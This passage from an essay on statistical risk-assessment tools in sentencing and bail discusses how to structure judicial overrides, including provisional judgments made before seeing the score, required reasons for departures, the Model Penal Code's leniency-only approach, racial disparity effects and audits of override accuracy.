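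The same 200 decisions are therefore useless in one row of the table and very valuable in another. Nobody can call an override good or bad without first choosing *k*. The calculation also covers only the prediction, and a sentencing judge may override a score because of how blameworthy the offender is.

### A judgment before the score and reasons after it

One of several designs between free advice and a binding rule is to have the judge or officer record a provisional decision before seeing the score. Green cites experiments in which this kind of step improved the decisions people made with an algorithm, and recommends more research on it. The provisional decision would also leave a record of any anchoring on the score.

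The drawback is that people may defend their first answer and ignore good advice. The step also takes time, though very little in a bail hearing, where the answer is usually yes or no. Probation services could adopt it most easily because their officers already enter a judgment on a screen. The Dutch service, for example, would only have had to swap the order of two screens.

Another option is to require reasons for departing from the recommendation. Kentucky accepted a few words, and federal probation officers' written reasons often repeated facts already in the score. A better rule would make officers state which fact justifies the override and whether the tool has already counted it. An officer could still raise the risk level of a man who had threatened his former wife, but would have to notice that the score already included his drug use.

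A duty to give reasons also pushes decisions in one direction, as Virginia's longer sentences for sexual assault suggest. If a legislature wants fewer people in prison, it should require judges to give reasons for sentences harsher than the recommendation, but not for more lenient ones.

### Force in the lenient direction only

According to *Statistical Risk Assessment* (2013), an article in the Minnesota Law Review, a 2011 draft of the Model Penal Code (section 6B.09, numbered 9.08 in the final text) directed each state's sentencing commission to develop instruments for estimating offenders' risk. The commission could include them in its guidelines once they "prove sufficiently reliable". The draft also advised judges to treat a low score as a mitigating factor and a ground for going below the recommended sentence.

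The final section goes further. As Reitz and Klingele explain, it allows but does not require judges to impose less than a mandatory minimum when a risk assessment identifies someone as an unusually low risk. The Code is much more cautious about using risk to justify prison. A judge must have reasonable grounds to believe that the person is dangerous and that prison is necessary to prevent serious reoffending, and an appeal court can check both.

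The statistical case for this asymmetry is that most people do not commit serious crimes after a conviction, so it is easier to identify people who won't than people who will. Suppose 100 of 1,000 offenders would commit a serious crime. A tool rates 400 people low risk, of whom 20 would commit one, and 200 people high risk, of whom 45 would. Shortening the sentences of the low-risk group would be a mistake for 20 people, while lengthening those of the high-risk group would be a mistake for 155. The low rating is right so often largely because 90% of all the offenders would not commit a serious crime anyway, but the two policies still differ greatly in how many people they harm by mistake.

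The practical evidence is less favourable than the Code's supporters thought. Reitz and Klingele cite Virginia as proof that a score can divert low-risk people from prison. *Statistical Risk Assessment* repeats the state's figures of 555 people diverted and more than $8.5 million saved between 1997 and 1999. But those figures predate the statewide programme, under which Stevenson and Doleac found that harsher sentences for everyone else cancelled out the leniency. A legislature therefore has to limit severity as well as encourage leniency. The Code's restrictions on prison for dangerous people might do this, if appeal courts enforced them. Kentucky's automatic release avoided the problem because the people it covered never came before a judge for a bail decision.

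Making lenient recommendations binding could also widen racial gaps. Reitz and Klingele use simplified rates of 1,000 prisoners per 100,000 Black residents and 200 per 100,000 white residents, a ratio of five to one. If low-risk ratings freed 20% of the Black prisoners and 25% of the white prisoners, roughly the proportions Virginia's score rated low-risk, the rates would fall by 200 and 50. Black communities would gain much more in absolute terms, but 800 Black and 150 white prisoners per 100,000 residents of each group would remain, raising the ratio to 5.3 to one. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether one cares more about the number of people in prison or the disparity between the groups.

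The phrase "sufficiently reliable" also needs a definition, and *Statistical Risk Assessment* proposed that the Code include one. The article also proposed that judges consider the uncertainty of each estimate. A judge who sees only a 25% risk cannot tell whether the plausible range is 24% to 26% or 10% to 40%.

Slobogin (2024) doubts that risk tools can achieve much within current American law. In theory they could reduce imprisonment and protect the public from the most dangerous people. But most states use determinate sentencing, in which the court fixes the length of the term, and Slobogin argues that this structure would have to change dramatically. Under one possible alternative, a court would set a deserved range, and prisoners would be released after serving the minimum unless a tool showed a high risk of violent crime. Release would then be the default, whereas in Louisiana it is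 the exception. Some people would still stay in prison because of a high score, and tools are least reliable when they predict high risk, so the deserved maximum would have to be a firm limit.

### Checking the overrides

Audits can show whether the people who override a tool are right more than half the time. A court could also give judges their own results. In experiments that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, laypeople were considerably worse at predicting reoffending when they did not learn immediately whether each answer was right.

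An audit can also identify what the better judges do differently. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied overrides by 62 bail judges and looked at information in the case reports that the algorithm did not use. Judges who beat the algorithm were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. A court could use such findings to give a recommendation more force only where overrides tend to fail. For example, it might ask for a second opinion before a judge jails a low-scoring person because of an out-of-state address, but otherwise leave judges free to decide.

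Audits are themselves biased, because some mistakes are easier to see than others. If a judge releases someone against the tool's advice and that person commits a crime, the crime goes on the judge's record, but no one can observe that a person the judge jailed would have been harmless. Publishing raw results would therefore give judges another reason to be severe, especially if they face election. Small courts have too little data to estimate the hidden mistakes, but they could pool their records across a state, as long as cases reach the judges in each court more or less by chance.
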